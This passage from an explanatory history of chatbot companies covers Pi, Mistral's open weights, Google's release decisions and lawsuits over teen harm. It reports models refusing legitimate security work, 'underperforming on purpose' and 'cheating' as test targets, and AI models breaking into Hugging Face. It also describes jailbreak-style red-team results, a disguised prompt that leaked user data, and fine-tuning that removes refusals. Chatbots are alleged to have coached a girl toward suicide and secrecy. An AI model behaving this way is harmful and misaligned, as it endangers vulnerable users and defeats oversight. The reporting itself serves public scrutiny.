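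That result is mixed evidence in the argument over Pi. It suggests that talking about feelings is not what makes people dependent, which supports Suleyman's case, but also that it doesn't reliably make them less lonely. Four weeks is also a short test of a product meant to accompany someone through life.

Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, assessed Character.AI's risks but did not measure its effects on a sample of users. It found that users formed emotional bonds with the service's characters without effective guardrails, and recommended that nobody under 18 use any social AI companion. Its reasoning is a stronger argument for Inflection's age limit than against Pi's design, because much of the harm it describes came from sexual role-play and encouragement of self-harm, which Pi is supposed to refuse.

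Neither piece of research tested Pi. Inflection published its own consumer survey in July 2026, but the findings it announced were about what people want from AI, such as a coach or a chef who suggests recipes, not how using Pi affects them. Pi's fixed personality and short replies may make it safer than the alternatives, but nobody has shown this by comparing its users with those of other products.

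### Suleyman and Simonyan leave and Pi continues

In March 2024, less than a year after the launch, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft. Microsoft also paid to license Inflection's technology, without buying the company, which continued to exist. *Inflection AI*, an encyclopedia entry, cites a New York Times article on such deals headlined "Buy Everything but the Company". Britain's competition regulator investigated the hiring and cleared it that September.

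People who relied on Pi now depended on a company that had lost most of the staff who built the chatbot. As a public benefit corporation, Inflection had duties to society, but these did not prevent Suleyman and Simonyan from leaving.

Inflection kept Pi running. In *The Future of Pi*, Sean White (2024), now Inflection's chief executive, announced a partnership with the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit, as part of giving users control of their data. In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) announced better voice and memory for Pi, along with reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools. It also launched Pi Journeys, an experiment that takes account of a user's contacts and relationships when the user becomes a parent, changes jobs or cares for a relative. The company still says it wants to bring people closer together. But Pi has lost some of the narrowness that Suleyman once presented as a safety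 feature, and Inflection now wants it to draw on much more information about its users.

### Suleyman on AI that seems conscious

At Microsoft, Suleyman began to argue that companies should not build AI that appears to be conscious. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) accepts that there is no evidence of conscious AI but says the illusion of consciousness is dangerous by itself. Some people already believe that a chatbot is a god, or have fallen in love with one. He expects others to campaign for AI rights, and thinks their claims will be hard to rebut because nobody can observe consciousness directly.

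He says such a system would need fluent language, an empathetic personality and a long memory. It would also need to claim to have experiences, show a sense of self and apparent desires, and set goals and act on them without asking permission. Developers could combine these features using existing methods, he says, so the illusion would arise from their choices rather than by accident.

As a remedy, he proposes that AI present itself only as AI and never claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want to live independently. He also suggests deliberately interrupting the illusion with moments that remind users of the system's limits, and thinks the law might need to require this. He still wants to build "the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable".

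By September 2026 Suleyman was more worried about what AI systems might do if developers trained them to think they could be conscious. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, he criticises the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which says Claude's moral status is uncertain. He argues that if Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, it does so because of its training, and this is not evidence of an inner life. He also thinks a system trained to believe it may have rights could be impossible to control. Dastin reports in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026) that Suleyman shares Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely. In an interview covered by TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous".

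The point about circular evidence is strong, but it means only that Claude's own statements can't settle whether Claude has experiences. Suleyman also runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, although he was distinguishing companions from people well before he joined. In 2023 he said that Pi shouldn't pretend to be human and called it "an 'it'". He writes that he has had these ideas in the back of his mind since Inflection began making Pi.

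Suleyman's position therefore continues the principle behind Pi but corrects some of the practice. Pi had the first three ingredients on his list, and Inflection promoted all of them. In its launch announcement, Inflection said that Pi "laughs easily" and was "eager to learn", phrases that invite people to imagine someone who is amused or curious. Pi opened its conversation with Gizmodo's reporter by asking how he was, and answered his joke with "Hahaha!" When he asked whether it could really want anything, Pi admitted that it had no human experiences, but Suleyman's later rules would require it to dispel the illusion without being asked.

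## Mistral publishes model weights without moderation, 2023 to 2026

Inflection ran Pi on its own servers, so it could change the chatbot after people had started using it. Mistral gave up that control over its first language model, the 7.3-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, by publishing the weights. In late September 2023, about five months after Arthur Mensch and his two co-founders started the company, it posted a magnet link on Twitter. File-sharing software could use the link to download the weights from other people's computers.

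Mistral AI announced its model in *Mistral 7B* (2023) and offered it under the Apache 2.0 licence for use "without restrictions". People could alter the model and sell products built on it. Mistral also published Instruct, a version fine-tuned for chat as a quick demonstration. The announcement now includes a warning that Instruct "does not have any moderation mechanism" and an invitation to help Mistral add guardrails.

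### What testers found and how Mistral answered

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, soon published a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* describes his list and the outlet's own tests. The model readily discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide, murder and making illegal drugs. Its refusals were inconsistent. For example, it would not explain how to beat a wife and suggested a therapist, but it answered a similar question about attacking a woman in the street.

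Röttger objected most to Mistral's silence. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to release them, and that it should have said from the start if it meant to share an unmoderated model. According to 404 Media, Mistral added the warning about moderation to its announcement and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, only after Röttger had posted his findings.

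In October 2023, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), a paper co-written by Mistral's three founders, proposed an optional safety prompt, a short text placed before the conversation that tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. Replacing it with Meta's prompt for Llama 2 lowered the score to 6.38. Llama 2 with its own prompt refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program, while Mistral 7B answered correctly.

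Jiang and colleagues also had the model moderate itself by classifying requests and replies as acceptable or harmful. On a test set they had compiled themselves, it had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6% for acceptable prompts. At those rates, given 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 harmful prompts, it would wrongly block 44 acceptable ones and let through about 6 harmful ones.

These are good results for a developer who wants a polite chatbot. They don't address Röttger's concern about what the model does without the prompt, which anyone who wants a harmful answer can leave out.

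Some developers who tried to turn on Mistral's safety prompt may not have received it. The hosted service offered the prompt as a setting called "safe_prompt", but Mistral AI's *Changelog* records in January 2024 that the instructions had wrongly called it "safe_mode". Until that month, the service ignored settings it didn't recognise without returning an error, so a developer who copied the wrong name would have received no safety prompt.

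### What Mistral cannot take back

Two researchers showed that a disguised prompt could make Le Chat, Mistral's own chatbot, leak a user's personal data. The company then added a defence for all its users at once in September 2024.

Mistral can't recall Mistral 7B. 404 Media explains that a file shared by magnet link stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it, and that nobody can alter it. Mistral can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone switch. Mistral AI's current page for the model, *Mistral 7B*, gives a retirement date of 30 March 2025 and still links to the weights. The model needs only 4 to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it can run on a good home computer, where Mistral can't monitor it.

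Safety training also offers limited protection. Mistral advertised its model as easy to fine-tune "on any task", which could include answering requests that the original would refuse. A user may not even need to fine-tune it, because Mistral also published the base model, which had no chat training and therefore no trained refusals.

### Mensch's case for open weights

Mensch argues that the company building an application should decide what the application may produce. A bank might want an assistant that discusses only accounts, while a crime writer needs one that can describe a murder. Mistral AI promised developers in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that they could "customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire" instead of depending on the biases of a closed provider.

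Leaving safeguards to builders works fairly well when a builder stands between the model and the public. A bank, for example, has lawyers, a regulator and customers it doesn't want to lose. But a person who downloads the model and asks it about suicide is both the builder and the user, so the duty to add safeguards falls on the person who most needs them. Builders also need to know what the model gets wrong, and Mistral had published no safety tests.

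Mensch also argues that openness lets outsiders examine a model. Mistral AI called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI", because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws. Röttger's list supports this, since he found serious faults within days without needing anyone's permission.

However, finding a fault in published weights doesn't remove it from the copies people already have. A company can also get much of the benefit by giving researchers access before release, as Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had wanted Google to do. Weights alone also don't reveal everything an auditor would want to know. Jiang and colleagues, for example, described the model's architecture in detail but not its training text.

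The third argument is that a small model adds little danger because its knowledge is already on the web. 404 Media agrees that the information is available but points out that people receive it differently. When someone asked how to kill his wife, Google's first result was a link to a domestic violence hotline, while Mistral 7B suggested methods. That difference could matter more to a person in a crisis than whether the information was already public.

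The argument is stronger for weapons that require rare expertise, which a model as weak as Mistral 7B was unlikely to supply. Meta's Llama 2 was already available to download, including base versions without safety training, so withholding Mistral 7B would not have stopped anyone from getting such a model. But this defence depends on the model being small and on others having released something similar, so it would weaken if Mistral achieved its goal of building the best open models in the world.

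### DeepMind kept its models and published its papers

While Mensch worked at DeepMind, the lab did not release the weights of its 280-billion-parameter language model, Gopher, whereas Mistral published the weights of its models. In December 2021 DeepMind published a long paper on Gopher that included tests for bias and toxic language. It also released a separate paper on the social risks of such models.

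DeepMind also withheld Chinchilla, which it described in March 2022. Mensch co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher with the same computing power and about four times as much text. Other labs could copy the method without having the model. That September, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, and withheld it too. People who tried to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule 8% of the time.

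In 2021 DeepMind let other scientists download AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so its decision to withhold language models was specific to that kind of system. Competition as well as safety could have influenced that decision.

Mistral AI listed the smallest models to score above 60% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The list began with DeepMind's Gopher in 2021 and Chinchilla in 2022, and ended with Mistral 7B, which was about a fortieth of Gopher's size. DeepMind had kept its models' weights private and published an analysis of their possible harms. Two years after Gopher, Mistral published the weights of Mistral 7B, which had a similar MMLU score, without such an analysis.

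### Closed models, moderation and European law

Mistral said in September 2023 that it would develop commercial models alongside its open ones. In February 2024 it launched Le Chat and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, which a DAIR.AI Academy summary of the same name describes as "closed-weight". The public could not download the weights, but Mistral offered business customers access to the weights of its commercial models so they could run them on their own systems.

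Mistral seems to have withheld the flagship's weights for commercial reasons, since it did not present the model as too dangerous to publish. Its later licences also suggest this. Mistral released the weights of a later Mistral Large under a research licence and invited companies to buy commercial rights. In December 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, it returned to a fully permissive licence for its largest model, Mistral Large 3, and published both the base and fine-tuned versions.

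Mistral added safety tools over the same period, mostly for customers to switch on themselves. It launched a moderation service in November 2024 and began letting developers set custom guardrails on its hosted service in March 2026. In August 2026, it introduced Shieldstral, a small model with open weights that checks text and images for harmful content.

Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights* describes the company's open models as "not tuned for safety", so that users can "test and refine moderation" for their own purposes. The page is undated, but it lists Magistral Small, which came out in June 2025. Leaving moderation to users was therefore still Mistral's stated policy nearly two years after Röttger's tests.

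Mensch took a similar position on the European Union's AI Act, arguing during negotiations in late 2023 that it should regulate applications and not the underlying models. The final Act, adopted in 2024, still places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but it exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk" under the Act.

In July 2025 Mensch joined executives of more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause before important parts of the Act took effect. The same month, Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The code covers transparency and copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. A company can dislike a law and still prepare to follow it, but by signing, Mistral accepted that the maker of a model has some duties regardless of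 who builds the application.

Mistral's public documentation remained thin. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a model card from December 2025, lists Mistral's methods for collecting and labelling training data as "Undisclosed". Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from the same month, found some relevant information in the terms of service but no clear statement of how Mistral uses customers' data in training.

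### Later safety tests

In May 2025 Enkrypt AI tested two Mistral models that accept images, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, using hostile prompts made of text and pictures. It reported that 68% of the prompts produced unsafe content. By its count, the models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text that could help someone sexually exploit children. They were 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

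Enkrypt sells safety testing and filters for AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about their models. Ratios can also make a small difference look large, because a model that fails 6% of the time fails 60 times as often as one that fails 0.1% of the time. The 68% figure doesn't have that problem, but it comes from prompts designed to make the models fail and doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see such replies.

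MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports a much better result in *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*. It tested Mistral Large together with a filter on its output and rated the combination "Very Good" overall, the second-highest of five grades, on its French safety test. The result is encouraging for a company that uses both, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to install the filter.

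Le Chat did worse on propaganda. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* describes an April 2026 test by NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims. NewsGuard gave the chatbot ten false claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources, presenting each in three ways.

| Type of prompt | What NewsGuard asked | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain question about the claim | 10% |
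| Leading | A question that treated the claim as true | 60% |
| Malicious | A request to turn the claim into social media posts | 80% |

With only ten claims, one answer changes a rate by ten percentage points, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. The failures are still awkward for Mistral, which had called open models the "strongest bet" for detecting misinformation. NewsGuard's *Mistral Le Chat AI chatbot repeats falsehoods half the time* describes how Le Chat confirmed a false story about a purchase by Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. The chatbot cited a fake news site whose owner had registered the address one day before publishing the story. Mistral runs Le Chat itself, so it can't pass responsibility for these answers to another developer. It did not respond to NewsGuard's request for comment.

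### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released its largest model much more carefully than its first. On 6 October 2026, it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own servers. Mistral said in *Introducing Mistral Large 4* that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities were testing the model with reduced moderation so that they could see more of what it could do. It published the weights 23 days later.

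| | Mistral 7B, 2023 | Mistral Large 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.3 billion parameters | About 1 trillion, with 52 billion active at a time |
| First access | Weights for everyone at once | Hosted preview, then weights for everyone |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, no restrictions on use | Mostly free, but companies that sell hosted access to models need Mistral's permission for commercial use |
| Safety work | No published tests at release | Outside testing and training to refuse malicious requests |
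| Hardware | A good home computer | Several data-centre chips |

This was staged access, but Mistral announced on the first day of the preview, before the testers could have finished, that it would release the weights by the end of the month. It also kept training the model during those three weeks, so anyone who tested it in the first week examined a weaker model than the one the public received. The extra training raised the model's score on a coding test from 28% to 41%, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

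Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the final version of the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, drawn from three established benchmarks. The other open models in the comparison ranged from 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 94% for Kimi K3. This high refusal rate is a big change for a company that once left safety almost entirely to its users. However, Mistral ran the comparison itself, and a person running the model privately can rephrase a refused request as many times as they like or fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

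When Mistral released the weights, it admitted that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company had noticed this since the preview and planned to strengthen its safeguards over the coming months. Mistral had also promised a detailed technical report but had not yet released one.

The old argument about small models does not apply to a model with a trillion parameters, and Mensch now emphasises the concentration of power. He calls open source essential to keep advanced AI from ending up "in the hands of a few actors" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, gave Nolan a more practical reason, that "it's impossible to cut off access" once weights are public (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).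 By contrast, a US export-control order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

Security teams have a good reason to want open models without moderation. A defender often has to reproduce an attack to understand it, and a closed model may refuse because the request looks like a criminal's. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but those models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

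But Mistral can't cut off a criminal's access either. Cornelißen points out that people who run the weights themselves get improved safeguards only by installing a new version. A hospital's security team would probably install it, but someone using Large 4 to break into the hospital could keep the old version.

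## Google speeds up its own releases, 2022 to 2026

Of the four labs, only Character.AI opened a chatbot to the public while Google was still refusing to release one. Anthropic launched Claude commercially in March 2023, Inflection released Pi in May, and Mistral published its first model in September. Google had already announced a public chatbot before these three releases, so the companies behind them were less daring than they seem when compared with Google in 2020.

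### Bard and its first mistake

About three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google had also created a faster review, the "Green Lane", so that the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics would approve them sooner. These plans show that Google was changing its standard for releasing products, not just launching more because the products had improved.

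Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. It initially ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model Google had kept from the public since 2021. In an advertisement, Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google said the mistake showed why it needed rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with trusted testers.

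This was almost exactly what Jeff Dean had warned Google's staff about in December, a confident false answer that damaged the company's reputation. Google went ahead anyway and opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. On 10 May it dropped the list and offered Bard in more than 180 countries. Google still released the chatbot in stages, but the stages now took three months in total.

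Google then accepted similar risks with other products. In February 2024 it published the weights of Gemma, a family of small models, five days before Mistral launched its first flagship model with closed weights. In May it began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results in the United States. One soon advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce. Google restricted the feature but kept it, even though search was the business its executives had once been most anxious to protect.

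### The reviewers who objected

In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's launch the month before because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to unnamed people who knew about the process, Jen Gennai, the head of the responsible innovation team, edited the reviewers' document to make the risks look less severe. Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it went ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks they had missed.

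Bloomberg published a similar account that month, based on internal messages and interviews with current and former employees. One employee had called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had told colleagues a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough, instead of the usual 99%, though child safety still had to reach 100%. If the fairness score measured the share of acceptable answers, lowering the bar from 99% to 85% would allow fifteen times as many unacceptable ones.

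Gennai and her critics disagree about the edits, but both accounts suggest that reviewers could not block Bard. Google's executives had always made the final decision on hard cases. They refused even a limited release of Meena in 2020, but launched Bard in 2023 over their own reviewers' objections. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of those objections.

### A chatbot for young users

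Google did drop one risky product in 2023, a chatbot called "Bubble Characters" that it had been developing for people born from 1997 onward (Shin, 2023, *Google quietly scraps an A.I. chatbot ‘interesting for Gen Z,’ report says*). According to a document that CNBC had seen, the chatbot spoke in a cartoonish voice, asked users about themselves and gave relationship advice. It would have been closer to Character.AI's product than anything Google had released.

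Google gave no reason for dropping Bubble Characters, and Shin says it is unclear whether child safety played any part. The decision may have reflected Google's old caution, since Michael Bennet, a US senator, had recently written to Sundar Pichai and other executives about the danger of chatbots to children, who are more impressionable and less able to tell fact from fiction. But Google "deprioritized" the project while reorganising the Assistant team to concentrate on Bard, so it may just have wanted the staff for something else.

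### The deal with Character.AI

In August 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, leaving the company in place. Quartz, citing Reuters, puts the price at $2.7 billion. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using its technology and license it to others. The deal required Noam Shazeer to return to Google. Goldman (2024) reports in *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign* that Daniel De Freitas and some of Character.AI's researchers came with him, and likens the arrangement to Microsoft's deal with Inflection five months earlier.

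Google probably wanted the people more than the product. Axios describes the payment as the price of hiring Shazeer and part of his team. He became a vice president of engineering and co-led Gemini, the family of models that had replaced LaMDA and after which Bard had been renamed. By then Google was releasing chatbots as quickly as its rivals, so his old complaint no longer applied. It could also afford the enormous training runs he had hoped Character.AI would pay for.

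There is no public record of Google examining how Character.AI's app affected users before Google signed the deal, though it may have done so privately. If the former employee quoted by The Information is right, Google had warned Character.AI about teenagers' safety earlier that year, so it had some reason to look. If Google had bought the whole company, it would have taken over an app with millions of users and any claims against it, and its lawyers would normally have investigated both. Google had much less reason to investigate when it was only getting a licence and some new employees. Families who later sued Character.AI also sued Google.

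Shazeer stayed for less than two years. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI. He called the decision difficult and said he was proud of what Google had built. He did not mention Google's caution, which had been his main reason for leaving in 2021. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

### The revised principles and model cards

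Google rewrote its AI Principles in February 2025 and removed the list of uses it had promised to avoid, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The revision changed less for chatbots, because Google still promises to release AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to use testing and monitoring to limit harm. Under the 2018 version, Google had refused to release LaMDA and then, in 2023, launched Bard, a chatbot based on it. This suggests that the principles didn't determine whether Google released a chatbot.

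Developers use model cards, which are short documents, to inform the public about a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Timnit Gebru co-wrote the paper that proposed them while she was at Google. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a fuller report was "forthcoming".

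Google published the card later that month, about three weeks after people could start using the model. Publishing late keeps outsiders from objecting while there is still time to act, though it doesn't mean Google skipped the tests.

A model card can also give a result without enough information to interpret it. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), this smaller model did worse in Google's own tests than the version it replaced, with unsafe output up by 4.1% when it wrote text and by 9.6% when it described images. A 4.1% increase would mean about four more unsafe replies if the older model had produced 100 in 10,000, but 41 more if it had produced 1,000. TechCrunch reported that Google attributed part of the increase to false positives, replies its automatic grader had wrongly marked as unsafe.

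### What Google tests for severe harm

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's scaling policy, it defines dangerous levels of ability in advance, which Google calls critical capability levels. Google tests whether a model is approaching one and, if the model reaches it, adds security for the weights and safeguards against misuse. Before launching such a model publicly, Google has to make a written case that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version as a way to identify and limit "severe risks from advanced AI models". That version added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation.

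Google applied the framework to Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model in autumn 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers these dangers, among others:

| Area | What could go wrong | What Google examined |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Someone uses the model to help make one | The model's abilities, including whether it underperformed on purpose; outside testers also took part |
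| Cyberattacks | Someone uses the model to break into computer systems | Its abilities, and how well its safeguards resist users' tricks |
| Harmful manipulation | Someone uses the model to change people's beliefs or behaviour, with severe results | Its abilities; outside testers also took part |
| AI research | The model speeds up AI development too much for people to manage the risks | Whether AI was speeding up the work as a whole or automating parts of it |
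| Loss of control | The model acts against its developer's wishes | Cheating, overreach and other signs of bad aims |

Google found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end, but reported that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Google also released Argon more gradually than Bard's critics might have expected. On 30 September 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that people who protect computer systems would get it first. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google had refused to give outsiders early access to Meena, but by 2026 it was giving them early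 access to its strongest model, much as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview.

### Harm to one user

The framework deals with large-scale harm. Even the section on manipulation, the part closest to ordinary conversation, is in the report's chapter on misuse, which is about people using Gemini against others. If a lonely girl asks Gemini every night whether she is ill, and it keeps agreeing that she might be, nobody is misusing the model to manipulate her, and one child's distress is far smaller than the harms the framework was designed to catch.

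Google handles this kind of harm under other rules. According to its progress report on responsible AI (Google, 2026), its content policies cover child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information, while the Frontier Safety Framework covers newer risks from the most advanced models. *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* says Google runs special safety tests for young users and consults experts in child development. Google's red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering all kinds of content and not just risks to children. Google acknowledges that younger users are especially vulnerable to forming strong emotional connections with AI.

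Google tests its models for harm to individuals, but it tells the public less than it once did about the standard a model has to meet. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, says the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety but doesn't say what they were. The LaMDA paper listed the safety objectives, gave the share of replies that met them and printed some of the failures, although LaMDA had no public users at the time.

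A test of single replies would also miss some of the danger. Each answer to the girl in the example might look kind and reasonable by itself, and a tester might notice a problem only after reading three months of them.

### Gemini for children and schools

Google opened Gemini to teenagers with school accounts in 2024 (Kelly, *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom*, June 2024). It was cautious about the default setting at first. Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* says that Gemini was off for teenage students until a school administrator turned it on, and that teenagers got a version designed for their age. In 2025, Google's *5 new ways we're helping students and young people learn and grow* announced that younger children would get access too, controlled by administrators at school and by parents at home through Family Link, Google's app for supervising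 a child's account.

Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* rated both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "High Risk". The group found that the filters gave some protection but let through some inappropriate material, and that Gemini failed to recognise serious symptoms of mental illness. It still considered chatbots safe for teenagers to use alone for schoolwork and creative projects, so it was not asking Google to withdraw the product. In a separate review, *Gemini K-12*, the group objected that the school version treated an 11-year-old much like an 18-year-old, and that administrators couldn't switch off its mental health support.

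In June 2026, Google nevertheless announced that it would make Gemini available to all students by default, and it did so around the start of the school year. According to Education Week (2026), Google argued that Gemini would help students work from their own course materials, and that districts had had time to prepare and could turn it off at any time.

They could not turn off the AI in Google Search. PBS explains that search has two AI features, both separate from the Gemini app. AI Overview writes a summary above the results. AI Mode answers questions in a conversation and remembers what the user said earlier. Asking a follow-up question about an Overview automatically opens AI Mode, so a student who looks something up could end up talking to a chatbot.

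Common Sense Media tested these features in 2026 and gave them its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". They failed in all five categories of severe harm, which included missing signs of suicide risk, and they completed all 180 homework assignments the testers gave them. Google disputed the assessment, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children and chose its own tests, so its ratings are not neutral measurements. Even without the tests, though, it is clear that a school could not remove the chatbot and keep Search.

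### The lawsuit over a school computer

In early November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google. The complaint calls her Emma. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but she could still reach AI Mode through Google Search on her school-issued Chromebook, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

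The rest of this account comes from her parents and their lawyers, and no court has yet decided whether it is true. They say that Emma had no history of mental illness when she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025, and that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, alleges that the chatbot told her she had several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Google's 2022 safety objectives for LaMDA had ruled out any medical advice.

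On 17 March the school's monitoring software, made by another company, flagged a document titled "Funeral". Emma's lawyers say the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, who then warned the family. Emma's mother logged into her account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father stepped in. Emma survived and now has weekly therapy.

Her parents accuse Google of defective design, negligence, failing to warn families, concealing the danger and breaking California's law on companion chatbots. They also say Google gives ordinary users complete records of their conversations with its AI but withholds them for student accounts, so neither schools nor parents can see what a child has been discussing.

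The lawyers' most serious accusation is that Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin knew that Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, was dangerous, and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. They cite tests by KORA, a non-profit research project, in which they say the model failed dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health and passed only three. Even if that summary is accurate, poor results do not show what executives knew before the launch. To prove that, the family would need evidence such as internal messages or testimony.

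It may also be hard to prove that the chatbot caused Emma's illness. Her distress grew as she used AI Mode more, but an unhappy child might turn to a chatbot more often. A court would probably want to see the conversations. If the chatbot suggested diagnoses that she had not raised and advised her to keep secrets, the conversations would be much stronger evidence than the number of messages.

José Castañeda, a Google spokesman, said the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, Google also said it had worked with medical professionals and academics on features that direct young people to emergency help. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma could return to the subject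 "over and over and over again". Google has moved the case from a California state court to a federal one.

In the same week, Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools for school students by default, reversing the change it had made that autumn. It planned to start in the United States and then extend the new default worldwide, but had set no date, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, expects the change in 2027. Google had probably been preparing a policy of this size before the parents sued, and it did not present the policy as a response to them.

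The change would not have given Emma's school the control it lacked. Schools will be able to choose between the existing AI features and a new one designed for schoolwork, but McNeal reports that those that reject both will lose Google Search as well. An executive told the New York Times that this was because "search and AI are deeply integrated", according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

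## Character.AI's young users, the lawsuits and the bankruptcy, 2024 to 2026

Another family had sued Google over a chatbot before Emma's parents did. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google, Character.AI and its two founders over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began a separate case against Character.AI, retells her account. Sewell's parents had limited his internet access when he was younger and warned him about bullies and predatory strangers, but they had never heard of large language models. He started using Character.AI at 14. Within about two months he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and having problems at school, and he was newly diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. He had sexual conversations with characters from the television series *Game of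 Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them and couldn't go a day without her. When he mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot echoed them. He was messaging the character shortly before he died.

No court has tested this account. A teenager who is becoming unwell may retreat to a chatbot, so the timing alone can't show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. The conversations are stronger evidence because they show how the product responded to a child who had said he was in danger.

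### The families who sued later

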